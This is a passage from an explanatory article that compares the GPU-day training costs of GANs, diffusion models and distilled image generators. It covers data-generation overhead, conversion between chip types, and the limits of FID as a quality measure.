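| Diffusion2GAN | 3 | 30–90 | 43.6 | 41–67% |
| Diffusion2GAN, stronger guidance | 12 | 120–360 | 119.2 | 50–75% |
| Diffusion2GAN from SDXL | 8 | up to 519 | 356.8 | up to 59% |

Including the time to generate training pairs, Diffusion2GAN takes roughly 74 to 134 A100-days and InstaFlow takes 199. Diffusion2GAN still takes less GPU time, but by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7 instead of the 4.2 that the published comparison implies.

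### Making the data during training

If the teacher generates its samples while the student trains, the measured training time includes the time spent generating them. *Image-Free Timestep Distillation via Continuous-Time Consistency with Trajectory-Sampled Pairs* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind, which is a variant of consistency distillation. Consistency distillation normally adds noise to a real image, and the teacher then estimates the direction from that noisy point towards a clean image.

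Tang's method needs only prompts. The teacher starts from pure noise and generates an image step by step, and every intermediate point becomes a training example. The teacher would have to compute a direction at each training point anyway, so the same passes generate the data and provide the student's training targets.

The team compared its method with two others that use real images, using a cluster of 32 V100s and 10.24 million training examples for each. Its method took 4,640 V100-hours (193 V100-days), compared with 7,680 V100-hours for Sana-Sprint and 7,965 for sCM. Its FID was also slightly better, at 6.52 compared with 7.04 and 7.46.

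Tang's method gets several training examples from each prompt, and most of the time it saves comes from running the text encoder (a network that turns each prompt into numbers) less often. In the standard method, encoding the prompts took about as long as the distillation itself. Loading and compressing images took less than 1% of the training time, although compression accounted for most of the memory use. Another team could save much of the same time by encoding all its prompts in advance, but the encoding time would then count as data preparation rather than training.

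Tang and colleagues warn that a student trained without real images may inherit the teacher's errors and produce less varied pictures. DMD2's discriminator is meant to correct such errors, which is why it needs real photographs.

Storing the teacher's output is still common. In *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) distilled text diffusion models. They stored the teacher's text before the first phase of training because generating it was the compute-intensive step and they could reuse each sample. In the second phase, the student generated its own samples and the teacher only evaluated them.

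The paper reports GPU time by phase. For the larger teacher, Dream-7B, the first phase took 1,433 H100-hours and the second took 394. The paper doesn't list the time spent generating the stored text separately, so it's unclear how much of the 1,433 hours, if any, went into that.

It can also be unclear how much of the data to count. Sun's team used Dream-7B to generate collections of up to a billion tokens (word fragments), but the best student in its tests of a standard distillation method used 300 million. Repeating only that result requires just the smaller collection, even though the full experiment needed all the data.

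### Captions, labels and other preparation

Preparing real images for training may also take GPU time. A captioning model can write more detailed descriptions than those found on the web, and a classifier can label images for filtering. Many image generators work on latents, compressed versions of images that a separate network has to compute. The same formula gives the cost of each task, with images counted instead of pairs.

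Even a quick task can take many GPU-days when it is repeated over millions of images. *No Safe Dose* used a model that reads images and text, running on four GPUs, to label 7.94 million pictures as safe or unsafe. This would take about 9 GPU-days if each GPU processed ten images per second, and about 92 at one image per second. The researchers later labelled the whole collection again with three other classifiers.

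The main training images for that study came from public collections that other people had made with the image generators FLUX and Midjourney. The Midjourney images had new captions generated with Google's Gemini. A GPU-day total for the study alone leaves out the GPU time spent on this earlier work, because a research team needs almost none to use an existing collection.

Other teams prepare the data themselves but leave that work out of the total. *Stretching Each Dollar* (2025), a paper on training image generators with a small budget, treats computing captions and latents in advance as a one-time cost and omits it.

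The effect of such omissions depends on the task. Liu's team needed about 0.01 seconds on an A100 to encode a prompt for Stable Diffusion, so 3.2 million prompts would take about 9 hours, which is negligible beside 199 A100-days. In the standard method that Tang's team examined, encoding the prompts took about as long as the distillation, so excluding it could nearly halve the reported GPU-days.

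### Spreading the cost over several runs

The argument for leaving out one-time computation is that several training runs can share the same data. For example, Liu's team tried nine combinations of settings when it distilled Stable Diffusion directly, all with the same 3.2 million pairs. Generating the pairs took 16 A100-days, and each training run took about 9.3. Counting the generation time in full for every run would give a total of 228 A100-days, although the actual total was about 100. Dividing the generation time among the runs gives about 11 A100-days per run instead of 25.

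The main experiment in *No Safe Dose* compared seven models trained on different selections from the same labelled collection, so adding the full cost of labelling to each model would count the same work seven times.

Dividing the GPU-days spent generating data among several training runs only makes sense if those runs actually happen. A team reproducing one model has to generate all the data itself, unless the original researchers have published it. Noise-image pairs are also harder to reuse than captions, because each pair is tied to one teacher and one set of sampling settings, while a caption describes a picture no matter which model trains on it. Kang's team, for example, generated separate sets of pairs for two guidance strengths of the same teacher.

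How data generation is counted can change which method appears to need less compute. DMD2 took 69 A100-days to distill Stable Diffusion and needed no generated training pairs. Diffusion2GAN took 43.6 A100-days for training plus an estimated 30 to 90 for generating pairs, so DMD2 needs less compute for a single student. If several Diffusion2GAN students share the pairs, the A100-days per student fall below DMD2's with two students at the low estimate or four at the high one.

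Papers should list the total GPU-days used to generate the data separately from those used for training, along with the number of training runs that used the data. Readers can then add the whole figure to the training total if they're starting from nothing, divide it among their runs if they plan several, or leave it out if they can download the data.

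## How are days on other chips converted into A100-days?

GPU-day totals can be added or compared directly only if they refer to the same chip. Converting a total into A100-days means multiplying it by the other chip's speed relative to an A100:

$$\text{A100-days}=\text{GPU-days on the other chip}\times k,\qquad k=\frac{\text{speed of the other chip}}{\text{speed of an A100}}$$

The correct $k$ for a pair of chips depends on the network, the software and the number format, because these affect the chips' relative speed. Researchers estimate $k$ from measured speeds, peak FLOP/s or memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processors.

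### Measured speed

The most reliable method is to time the same network on both chips, since the timing includes any delays that a data sheet leaves out. The result applies to another model only if its network, batch size and software are similar.

A common assumption is that one A100-day equals 2.2 V100-days. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* uses this factor for its V100-day figures. The factor comes from a published chart of speeds for a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again, and the two chips weren't timed for the paper itself. The choice was reasonable because the paper's own models were also U-Nets. Dividing by 2.2 recovers the original A100 time, so the 271 V100-days of the larger ImageNet model become 123 A100-days.

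Even for U-Nets, measurements disagree. The *StableRep* timings for Stable Diffusion give a factor of about 2.9, though for generating images, not for training.

The factor is even less certain for other kinds of network. In *PixArt-α*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a text-to-image model for 1,656 V100-days. The model is a transformer, which splits the image into patches and processes them as a sequence. They converted the total into 753 A100-days using the U-Net factor of 2.2, and into 332 using a factor of 5 for transformers. The factor of 5 fits this type of network better, but they used 753 in their main comparisons, which makes their own model appear to need more compute.

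Conversions from Google's TPU chips are often less well justified. Dhariwal and Nichol counted two TPUv3-days as one V100-day without giving a reason. At 2.2 V100-days per A100-day, this makes one A100-day equal to 4.4 TPUv3-days, and the 128 to 256 V100-days they listed for BigGAN-deep at 256 pixels become 58 to 116 A100-days. A TPUv3 chip has two cores, so the factor of 2 would make sense if their TPU-days count cores instead of chips. In that case, applying it to whole chips would give half the correct number.

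### Peak speed

If nobody has timed the two chips on a similar network, the ratio of their peak speeds is the easiest substitute. The 16-bit peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s for an H100 and 312 trillion for an A100, so $k$ is 3.17. This ratio works best for networks that spend most of their time on large matrix multiplications, and it assumes both chips reach the same utilisation.

The two peaks must also be of the same kind. Data sheets for recent Nvidia chips list a "sparse" peak, which is twice the ordinary "dense" one. A chip can reach the sparse peak only by skipping zeros in a fixed pattern in the weights, and normal training doesn't produce that pattern. Dividing the H100's sparse peak by the A100's dense peak would give a ratio of 6.3.

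Baranowski, Chen and Nießner (2026) use dense peaks and round the H100 factor to 3 in *OneCanvas*, a paper on a model that answers questions about 3D scenes. They call their converted figures an upper bound, because slow memory and communication between machines can keep an H100 from being three times as fast. But the real speedup can exceed the ratio of peaks. The A100's peak is 2.6 times the V100's, which is about 120 trillion FLOP/s, yet the A100 was 2.9 times as fast in the *StableRep* timings. This can happen when the newer chip achieves higher utilisation, for example because its larger memory has room for bigger batches.

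*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* also uses a factor of 3, which is deliberately high. It calculates how many prompts it takes before extra training of an image generator uses less compute than generating 16 images per prompt and keeping the best one. For a training method that takes about 90 H100-hours, or 270 A100-hours at this factor, the break-even point is about 36,000 prompts. A factor of 1.67 would lower that to about 20,000. The high factor is cautious here because it raises the estimate of training compute.

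### Memory bandwidth

A chip can't calculate faster than its memory supplies the numbers. A simple model of its speed is

$$\text{speed}=\min(P,\; I\times W)$$

where $P$ is the peak speed, $W$ is the memory bandwidth, and $I$ is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it moves. An A100 moves about 2,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s), so it needs at least 156 operations per byte to reach its peak. An H100 moves 3,350 GB/s and needs 295, because Nvidia increased its peak speed more than its bandwidth.

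For a task with 500 operations per byte, both chips can run at peak speed, and the H100 is 3.17 times as fast. At 10 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H100's advantage falls to the bandwidth ratio of 1.67. At 200 operations per byte, the A100 can still reach its peak, but memory bandwidth limits the H100 to 670 trillion FLOP/s, or 2.1 times the A100's speed.

Large matrix multiplications do many operations per byte because they reuse each number many times, while simple steps such as rescaling a layer's output do few. Small batches also lower the operations per byte, because each load of the weights serves fewer examples. The bandwidth ratio therefore suits small batches and networks with many simple steps. Most training mixes both kinds of work, so if the software uses both chips equally well, the H100 should be between 1.67 and 3.17 times as fast as the A100.

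### How far the answers spread

The table converts 1,000 GPU-days on each chip into A100-days. The V100's peak is the one Dhariwal and Nichol used, and the other figures come from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | A100-days by peak speed | A100-days by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 120 | 900 | 385 | 450 |
| A6000 | 154.8 | 768 | 496 | 384 |
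| A100 | 312 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 3,350 | 3,170 | 1,675 |
| H200 | 989 | 4,800 | 3,170 | 2,400 |

For the V100, the measured U-Net factor of 2.2 gives 455 A100-days, 18% more than the peak ratio gives. The *StableRep* timings give about 350, and the transformer factor of 5 gives 200. The highest estimate is 2.3 times the lowest, and most of the difference comes from the type of network.

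For the H100, the peak ratio gives almost twice as many A100-days as the bandwidth ratio. The bandwidth ratio is also uncertain because papers often don't specify which version of the A100 they mean. With the original 40-gigabyte version, which has a bandwidth of only 1,555 GB/s, 1,000 H100-days become about 2,150 A100-days instead of 1,675.

*OneCanvas* shows how much the choice of method can affect a comparison. Training took 518 hours on A6000s, a workstation card, which Baranowski and colleagues converted into 259 A100-hours by peak speed. They compared this with two rival models:

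| Comparison with *OneCanvas* | SpaceMind (1,600 H100-hours) | SenseNova-SI (9,216 H100-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed for all chips | 19 times | 107 times |
| Bandwidth for the H100, peak speed for the A6000 | 10 times | 59 times |
| Bandwidth for all chips | 13 times | 77 times |

The middle row is the paper's own cautious version. It lowers the rivals' totals but leaves the A6000 total at 259 A100-hours. The last row uses bandwidth for the A6000 as well, which reduces that total to 199.

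*OneCanvas* needed at most a tenth as much compute as either rival under all three conversions, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the method. A larger uncertainty in the SenseNova-SI figure is the type of GPU, which its developers didn't publish. Baranowski's team assumed H100s. If the chips were A100s, the model used about 36 times as much compute as *OneCanvas*, not 107.

### Numerical precision

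A chip's peak speed depends on the format in which it stores and multiplies numbers. The traditional format for training, FP32, uses 32 bits per number. BF16 uses 16 bits, which halves the memory needed and lets the chip multiply much faster. It covers nearly the same range of sizes as FP32 but keeps fewer digits. TF32, which Nvidia introduced with the A100, is a compromise in which numbers are stored in 32 bits but the chip rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying.

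An A100's peak speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 156 trillion in TF32. A full day at peak speed comes to 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations in BF16 and half as many in TF32. Two models can therefore have the same number of A100-days even though the maximum number of operations was twice as high for the one that used BF16.

GigaGAN, a text-to-image GAN with a billion weights, was trained in TF32 for 4,783 A100-days. That is enough time for at most as many operations as about 2,390 A100-days in BF16, though 4,783 is still the correct measure of chip time. Using BF16 would not necessarily have halved the training time, because some of that time is spent waiting for data, and GAN training can become unstable when the numbers have fewer digits.

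Precision also affects conversions between chips. The V100 supports neither TF32 nor BF16. It is fast in FP16, an older 16-bit format, but its FP32 peak is only about 16 trillion FLOP/s. A team that runs its code in FP32 on a V100 and in TF32 on an A100 can therefore see a much larger speedup than the 16-bit ratio of 2.6. That may be how Chen's team arrived at a factor as high as 5 for transformers. The latent diffusion paper doesn't give the number format behind its factor of 2.2 either, so it may not apply to 16-bit training.

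### Tracing the Imagen figure

Google trained Imagen, a text-to-image diffusion model, on its own TPUv4 chips. Chen and colleagues list it at 7,132 A100-days and cite GigaGAN as the source of their figures for other models. But the GigaGAN paper gives approximately 4,755 TPUv4-days for Imagen. Multiplying 4,755 by 1.5 gives 7,132.5, so Chen and colleagues almost certainly counted each TPUv4-day as 1.5 A100-days.

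Neither paper justifies its number where it appears. *GigaGAN* gives its figure in a table caption, without a calculation. The notes to the *PixArt-α* table explain how the team converted its own V100-days but don't mention a conversion for Imagen. A reader who sees only that table would think 7,132 came directly from *GigaGAN*.

The factor of 1.5 is plausible but uncertain. It can't be the ratio of peak speeds, because the TPUv4's 16-bit peak of 275 trillion FLOP/s is lower than the A100's, and that ratio would give only about 4,190 A100-days. It may come from measured speeds. *TPU v4* (2023), a paper by Google's engineers, reports that the chip is 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as the A100 in systems of similar size. This gives 5,700 to 8,100 A100-days, and 7,132 is near the middle of that range. But those tests used other networks, and Google was evaluating its own chip.

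The conversion factor can change which model appears to need more compute. If one TPUv4-day counted as one A100-day, Imagen and GigaGAN would have nearly identical totals, 4,755 and 4,783 A100-days. Imagen's total is 49% higher than GigaGAN's with the factor of 1.5, but 12% lower with a factor based on peak speed.

The uncertainty grows when both figures in a comparison involve a conversion. Chen's published figures imply that Imagen took 9.5 times as many A100-days as *PixArt-α*. The ratio could be as low as 5.6, using the lowest Imagen estimate and the higher *PixArt-α* figure, or as high as 24, using the highest Imagen estimate and the lower *PixArt-α* figure. *PixArt-α* needed far less compute in either case, but the published ratio is much less precise than it looks.

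### Newer chips and formats

Newer chips make the A100 less useful as a common unit, because their advantage over it varies more with the task. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so converting by peak speed gives both the same factor. But the H200's memory is 43% faster, which can speed up training that is limited by memory speed. Counting each as three A100s ignores this difference. The B200, a later chip, has roughly seven times the A100's 16-bit peak speed but only about four times its memory bandwidth, so its factor also depends heavily on which measure is used.

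The GB200 combines two GPUs and a conventional processor in one unit, so a GB200-hour can mean an hour on one GPU or an hour on the whole unit. The *No Safe Dose* study's 2,900 GB200-hours would represent twice as much GPU time if they counted whole units rather than single GPUs. Its other total, 3,400 H100-hours, converts to 5,700 A100-hours based on bandwidth or 10,800 based on peak speed.

Lower-precision formats widen the range further. An H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers at twice its 16-bit peak speed, and the B200 also supports 4-bit numbers. The A100 has no comparable fast format for training, so it would do the same work in 16 bits. By peak speed, an H100-day in 8-bit equals 6.3 A100-days. But developers usually keep some calculations in 16 or 32 bits, so the right factor depends on how much of the network runs in 8-bit.

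An H100-day can thus count as 1.7 to 6.3 A100-days, depending on the conversion method and the number format. Researchers should report the original GPU-hours, the exact chip and the number format alongside any converted total, so that readers can redo the conversion when someone publishes a better measurement.

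## How do GANs, diffusion models and distilled models compare in GPU-days?

The best-known comparison of GANs and diffusion models, from 2021, used ImageNet and collections of images of a single subject, such as horses. The diffusion models reached a better FID for a similar amount of GPU time. In later comparisons of text-to-image models, two large GANs took less GPU time than Stable Diffusion but also processed far fewer images. Distilled models took the least because each started from an already trained diffusion model.

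### ImageNet and LSUN in 2021

Dhariwal and Nichol compared their diffusion model, ADM ("ablated diffusion model"), with BigGAN-deep on ImageNet images 256 pixels wide. BigGAN-deep, a GAN from 2018, was still the leading model at the time. One version of ADM makes the full-size image directly. Another makes an image 64 pixels wide, which a second diffusion model enlarges. Both versions use a form of guidance, in which a separate classifier steers the sampling steps towards the requested class.

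| Model | V100-days | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 128–256 | 6.95 | 0.28 |
| ADM with enlargement, short training | 126 | 4.93 | 0.52 |
| ADM with enlargement, long training | 359 | 3.85 | 0.53 |
| ADM at full size, 750,000 iterations | 393 | 6.49 | 0.50 |
| ADM at full size, 1.98 million iterations | 962 | 4.59 | 0.52 |

Recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of what the model generates. A low value means the model misses many kinds of image.

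The cheapest ADM had a better FID than BigGAN-deep and almost twice the recall, for no more GPU time than the low estimate for the GAN. (Its total is given as 126 V100-days, but the parts, 110 and 10, add up to 120, so one of the numbers is slightly wrong.) The last row alone overstates how much GPU time diffusion needs. The model in that row used four to eight times as much as the GAN, but much of that time improved the FID only a little. Going from 750,000 to 1.98 million iterations took another 569 V100-days and lowered the FID by 1.9, while the version with enlargement reached nearly the same score in about an eighth of the total time.

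This doesn't show that diffusion models always use GPUs more efficiently, because BigGAN-deep was three years old by then and its V100-days are a rough conversion from TPU time. A later GAN, StyleGAN-XL, reached an FID of 2.32 on the same test with 166 million weights, about a quarter as many as ADM.

Dhariwal and Nichol also trained ADM on parts of LSUN, a large collection of photographs sorted by subject. On horses, StyleGAN2 took 130 V100-days and scored an FID of 3.84, while ADM took 116 and scored 2.57. On cats, StyleGAN2 took 115 V100-days and scored 7.25, while ADM took 92 and scored 5.57.

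At the training speeds behind these estimates, StyleGAN2 needed about 0.11 V100-seconds per training image and ADM about 0.16. StyleGAN2's total on horses was higher only because it processed about 100 million images, compared with 64 million for ADM. At the speed of the later StyleGAN2-ADA, processing 100 million images would take about 28 V100-days, a quarter of ADM's total. The two GANs aren't identical, but the difference in speed changes the total by much more than the 11% between the published totals.

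### Latent diffusion

Unlike ADM, which works on pixels, the models in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* work on latents, so each pass through the network handles far fewer numbers. The best one on ImageNet took 271 V100-days to train and scored 3.60, better than any ADM in the table above. Training the compression network took another 29 V100-days, which the paper lists separately. The model generates 0.4 images per second on an A100, compared with 0.07 for the full-size ADM. Another latent model took only 91 V100-days but scored 8.11, worse than BigGAN-deep.

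Latent diffusion took less GPU time to train than StyleGAN2 but had higher (worse) FID scores. On photographs of churches, it took 18 V100-days and scored 4.02, while StyleGAN2 took 64 and scored 3.86. On faces, it took 26 V100-days and scored 4.98, while StyleGAN2 took 32 and scored 3.8. StyleGAN2's GPU time for faces is an estimate that assumes 25 million training images. The paper gives it as 32.13 days, probably a misreading of Nvidia's "32 days and 13 hours", which is 32.54 days.

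The latent diffusion team also compared two diffusion models at matched compute, both trained to enlarge small ImageNet images. The latent model did better, scoring 2.6 against the pixel model's 5.1 (lower is better). *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly found that large text-to-image models converged substantially more slowly when trained directly on pixels than on latents. A comparison between GANs and diffusion models therefore depends heavily on which kind of diffusion model it includes.

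### Text-to-image models

The table lists the main text-to-image models with published training costs. Costs are in A100-days unless marked otherwise. "Images seen" counts an image again each time training reuses it. FID scores are from COCO with 30,000 images, usually at 256 pixels. Generation times are for one image on an A100, except for Imagen, which ran on a TPUv4.

| Model | Type | Training cost | Images seen (billions) | FID | Seconds per image | Origin of the cost figure |
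|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | Diffusion | 41,667 | 5.63 | 10.39 | – | Listed by PixArt-α's developers |
| Imagen | Diffusion | 4,755 TPUv4-days | 15.36 | 7.27 | 9.1 | Listed by GigaGAN's developers |
| Parti | Autoregressive | 320 TPUv4-days (implausible) | 3.69 | 7.23 (largest version) | – | Listed by GigaGAN's developers |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion | 6,250 | 3.16 | 9.62 | 2.9 | 150,000 A100-hours, stated by its developers |
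| StyleGAN-T | GAN | 1,792 | 0.60 | 13.90 | 0.10 | 64 GPUs × 28 days |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4,783 | 0.98 | 9.09 | 0.13 | Stated by its developers |
| RAPHAEL | Diffusion | 60,000 | – | 6.61 | – | Listed by PixArt-α's developers |
| InstaFlow-0.9B | Distilled | 199, plus the teacher | 0.07 | 13.10 | 0.09 | Calculated from timed iterations |
| PixArt-α | Diffusion | 753 | 3.3 | 7.32 | – | 1,656 V100-days ÷ 2.2 |

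The counts of images seen for StyleGAN-T, InstaFlow and PixArt-α come from multiplying their published iterations by their batch sizes.

The figure of 6,250 A100-days for Stable Diffusion comes from the model card its developers published in 2022, which gives 150,000 A100-hours. Such a round number is probably an estimate. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* later used it for version 1.5 of the model, and Liu and colleagues used it for version 1.4. They cite the latent diffusion paper as the source, but that paper came out before Stable Diffusion.

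The InstaFlow benchmark timed the same network, so it can be used to roughly check the stated figure of 6,250 A100-days. At the benchmark's rate of 400,000 training images per A100-day, 3.16 billion images would take 7,900 A100-days, so the stated figure is about the right size. Larger batches per GPU, or smaller images early in training, could explain why it is a fifth lower.

**StyleGAN-T**'s 1,792 A100-days were a budget, not the amount of training the model needed. Sauer and colleagues expected the budget to be too small for the best high-resolution results. They also list the GPU time for each stage of training, which adds up to 1,736 A100-days, 3% less than the budget. The figures for individual stages differ more. The text gives five days, or 320 A100-days, for the final stages at higher resolution, while the list gives 196 A100-days.

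**PixArt-α.** Chen and colleagues trained this model in five stages:

| Stage | Image width in pixels | V100-days | Images seen (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures | 256 | 88 | 307 |
| Matching images with text | 256 | 672 | 1,709 |
| High-quality images | 256 | 416 | 1,025 |
| High-quality images | 512 | 320 | 256 |
| High-quality images | 1,024 | 160 | 6 |

The training stages add up to 1,656 V100-days, or 753 A100-days at the team's conversion rate of 2.2. Other versions of the paper give 675 A100-days. Leaving out the last stage gives 1,496 V100-days, or 680 A100-days, so the 675 figure may cover training only up to 512 pixels, though no combination of stages gives exactly 675.

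Chen's team credits the GigaGAN paper for its data on other models, but that paper gives no training cost for RAPHAEL or DALL·E 2. The DALL·E 2 figure of 41,667 A100-days is almost exactly one million GPU-hours divided by 24. RAPHAEL's 60,000 A100-days is also a round number, probably a GPU count multiplied by an approximate duration. If that figure is right, RAPHAEL used 80 times as much GPU time as PixArt-α to reach an FID of 6.61, compared with PixArt-α's 7.32.

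**Parti.** The GigaGAN paper gives about 320 TPUv4-days, which can't be right for Parti's largest version, with 20 billion weights. Training a model of this kind takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Even with only 256 tokens per image, the total for 3.69 billion images would be

$$6\times(20\times10^{9})\times256\times(3.69\times10^{9})\approx1.1\times10^{23}\ \text{operations}$$

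A TPUv4 running at its peak of 275 trillion FLOP/s for 320 days performs about 7.6 × 10²¹ operations, a fifteenth of that. The 320 days could be for Parti's smallest version, which has 750 million weights, but that version had an FID of 10.71. Dividing the largest version's score by 320 days would make autoregressive models look far more efficient than they are.

### Cost per training image

GigaGAN took 23% fewer A100-days than Stable Diffusion and had a slightly better FID. It is tempting to conclude that GANs are cheaper to train. Dividing the GPU time by the number of images seen gives a different picture:

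$$\text{A100-seconds per image}=\frac{86{,}400\times\text{A100-days}}{\text{images seen}}$$

Training took 0.42 A100-seconds per image for GigaGAN and 0.17 for Stable Diffusion. GigaGAN used about 2.5 times as much GPU time per image but processed less than a third as many images. At that rate, GigaGAN would have taken about 15,400 A100-days to process the 3.16 billion images that Stable Diffusion processed.

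Several factors probably explain the higher GPU time per image. For every batch, the generator makes a set of images, the discriminator scores these and a set of real ones, and then both networks are updated. GigaGAN's discriminators have about half a billion weights in total, on top of the billion in the generator and the network that enlarges its output. Other pretrained networks also evaluate the images during training, and GigaGAN used the slower TF32 number format.

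The count of 0.98 billion images is slightly uncertain. GigaGAN's base generator, which makes images 64 pixels wide, trained for 1.35 million iterations with batch sizes between 512 and 1,024, so it saw between 0.69 and 1.38 billion images. The network that enlarges its output saw another 0.18 to 0.29 billion. If the published count excludes the enlarging network's images, the training compute estimate falls to between 0.32 and 0.36 A100-seconds per image, which is still about twice Stable Diffusion's.

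Training StyleGAN-T took an average of about 0.26 A100-seconds per image. The figure was 0.16 at 16 pixels, 0.33 at 64 pixels, and between 0.4 and 0.5 at 128 pixels and above. About 94% of the training images were at most 64 pixels wide, so a longer period of high-resolution training would have raised both the average and the total.

PixArt-α used the least GPU time per training image of the models in the table, about 0.02 A100-seconds. Chen and colleagues emphasise that it used 25 million distinct images, 1.25% of Stable Diffusion's two billion. Counting repeats, however, PixArt-α was trained on 3.3 billion images, slightly more than Stable Diffusion, so the saving came from using less GPU time on each one.

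Much of that is due to image size. About 92% of PixArt-α's examples were 256 pixels wide and took 0.02 to 0.04 V100-seconds each, while an example at 1,024 pixels took about 2.25 V100-seconds. The total also excludes the time spent computing latents and text features in advance.

We can't tell from these figures whether a GAN needs fewer images than a diffusion model to reach the same quality. GigaGAN may have learned more from each image, or its developers may have stopped training earlier. They had not seen quality level off as the model grew. A smaller version with 164 million generator weights scored 13.67 at 64 pixels after 25.6 million images. The final base generator, with four times as many weights and at least 27 times as many images, scored 9.18. The developers increased both at once, so it's unclear how much the extra training contributed.

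More GPU time doesn't reliably improve a GAN either, unless its design can use the extra time. Before adding their own changes, GigaGAN's developers made a StyleGAN2 generator 5.7 times larger and trained it for the same number of iterations. Its FID got worse, from 29.91 to 34.07. In a small training setup, Sauer and colleagues lowered the FID from 51.88 to 20.52 by changing the design. A GAN's GPU-days therefore reflect how well it was designed as well as how much computation the approach requires.

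### Distilled models

InstaFlow-0.9B and StyleGAN-T are nearly equal in speed and FID. InstaFlow takes 0.09 seconds per image and scores 13.10, while StyleGAN-T takes 0.10 seconds and scores 13.90. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, InstaFlow, the distilled model, needs about a ninth as much GPU time, 199 A100-days compared with 1,792 for StyleGAN-T.

But the 199 A100-days exclude training the teacher, Stable Diffusion. Including it brings the total to about 6,450 A100-days, 3.6 times as much as StyleGAN-T. The higher total applies only to a team that would have to train Stable Diffusion itself instead of downloading it. StyleGAN-T did not need a diffusion teacher, although it also relied on pretrained networks to process prompts and evaluate images.

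More GPU-days don't always produce a better student. Liu's team distilled the larger InstaFlow-1.7B from the same retrained teacher in 39.6 A100-days, compared with 108 for the smaller student. Its FID was still better, at 11.83 versus 13.10. The larger network takes 0.12 seconds per image, so part of the computation has moved from training to use.

Distillation reduces total GPU time if people generate enough images. InstaFlow saves 0.79 seconds per image compared with Stable Diffusion at 25 steps, so it takes about 22 million images to offset the 199 A100-days used to train it.

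GigaGAN's developers also compared it with distilled diffusion models on a COCO test with 5,000 images, where lower scores are better. GigaGAN scored 21.1, and a version of Stable Diffusion made by progressive distillation scored 26.0 at best. Liu and colleagues used the same test protocol and got 23.4 and 22.4 for their two distilled models, so GigaGAN was still slightly ahead. Later methods narrowed the gap further. Diffusion2GAN took an estimated 74 to 134 A100-days to train, not counting its teacher's training, and scored 9.29 on the larger COCO test, close to GigaGAN's 9.09.

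The two papers report nearly identical FIDs for progressive distillation, but at different step counts. Liu's team lists 37.2 with one step and 26.0 with two, while the GigaGAN paper lists 37.3 with two steps and 26.0 with four. One of the papers has probably mislabelled the step counts. Liu's team read the scores off a published chart because the model wasn't available.

### Why equal FID doesn't mean equal quality

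All these comparisons use FID to judge whether a model that took fewer GPU-days is as good as one that took more. The GigaGAN paper warns against relying on FID. GigaGAN scored better than DALL·E 2, at 9.09 compared with 10.39, but its developers write that its images are "not necessarily better" and fall short of DALL·E 2's in realism and in following the prompt. When asked for a loft bed, for example, GigaGAN had trouble with the number of legs. The developers suggest that its better score may be specific to this COCO test.

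They found an even clearer mismatch on ImageNet. Of the four models they compared side by side, StyleGAN-XL had the best FID (2.32), but its images looked worse than those from GigaGAN (3.45) and ADM (4.01). One possible reason is that StyleGAN-XL learns partly from a pretrained ImageNet classifier. FID also relies on a network trained to classify ImageNet, so learning from a similar one could improve the score without making the images look better.

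The same image generator can also have very different FIDs depending on how much guidance is used, without any further training. The latent diffusion model that took 271 V100-days scores 10.56 without guidance and 3.60 with it. Too much guidance makes the score worse. Raising ADM's guidance to ten times its best setting increased the share of realistic images from 0.82 to 0.88 but reduced variety, and the FID worsened from 4.59 to 9.11.

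Stable Diffusion's score is 9.62 in the GigaGAN paper and 8.59 in Sauer and colleagues' comparison. GigaGAN's score of 9.09 lies between them, so whether the GAN or the diffusion model scores better depends on the source.

Image size can also reverse a ranking. At 64 pixels, after about 1,540 A100-days, StyleGAN-T scored 7.30, better than Stable Diffusion's 8.40 and the 7.60 of eDiff-I, another diffusion model. At 256 pixels, StyleGAN-T's score worsened to 13.90, while eDiff-I's improved to 6.95. Sauer's team concluded that the layers that add detail were the weak point.

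Comparing models by GPU-days and FID can miss the benefits of some training. StyleGAN-T used 190 A100-days, 11% of its total, to adjust the network that encodes the prompt. This made the images match their prompts better but left FID practically unchanged.

Chen and colleagues argue that human judgement is a better test, citing evidence that models with a better FID on COCO can produce less attractive pictures. In their own study, 50 people ranked images made from 300 prompts and placed PixArt-α above four other diffusion models, including DALL·E 2, for both quality and match with the prompt. The study didn't include a GAN, so it doesn't show whether GigaGAN or StyleGAN-T offers more quality per GPU-day.

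### Comparisons on the same data

The text-to-image models differ in training images, text encoders and resolution as well as in type, so comparing models trained on ImageNet is fairer. A version of GigaGAN trained on ImageNet scored 3.45 (lower is better), slightly better than latent diffusion's 3.60 but worse than the 2.27 of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model built as a transformer. Counting repeats, GigaGAN's base generator was trained on about 307 million images, its enlarging network on 159 million and the latent diffusion model on 214 million. GigaGAN's developers used 64 A100s for each of its two parts but don't give the number of days, so the GPU time is unknown.

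The closest comparison between a GAN and a diffusion model is in enlarging ImageNet pictures from 64 to 256 pixels. GigaGAN's network scored 1.2 after seeing about 41 million training images, and needs one pass per picture. A latent diffusion model scored 2.8 after about 55 million, and needs 100 steps. The GAN had 359 million weights and the diffusion model had 169 million. Enlarging is also easier for a GAN than generating pictures from text, because each result can be compared with a correct full-size image, which makes training more stable. Neither paper gives the GPU-days for this experiment, so even this comparison can't show which approach achieved more with the same GPU time.

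## What do published GPU-day figures leave out?

Most published GPU-day figures cover one training run, sometimes together with generating the data for it. They leave out the training of older models that the new one builds on, the experiments before the final run, and the GPU time later spent generating images. Some also omit captioning and other data preparation.

### Inherited models

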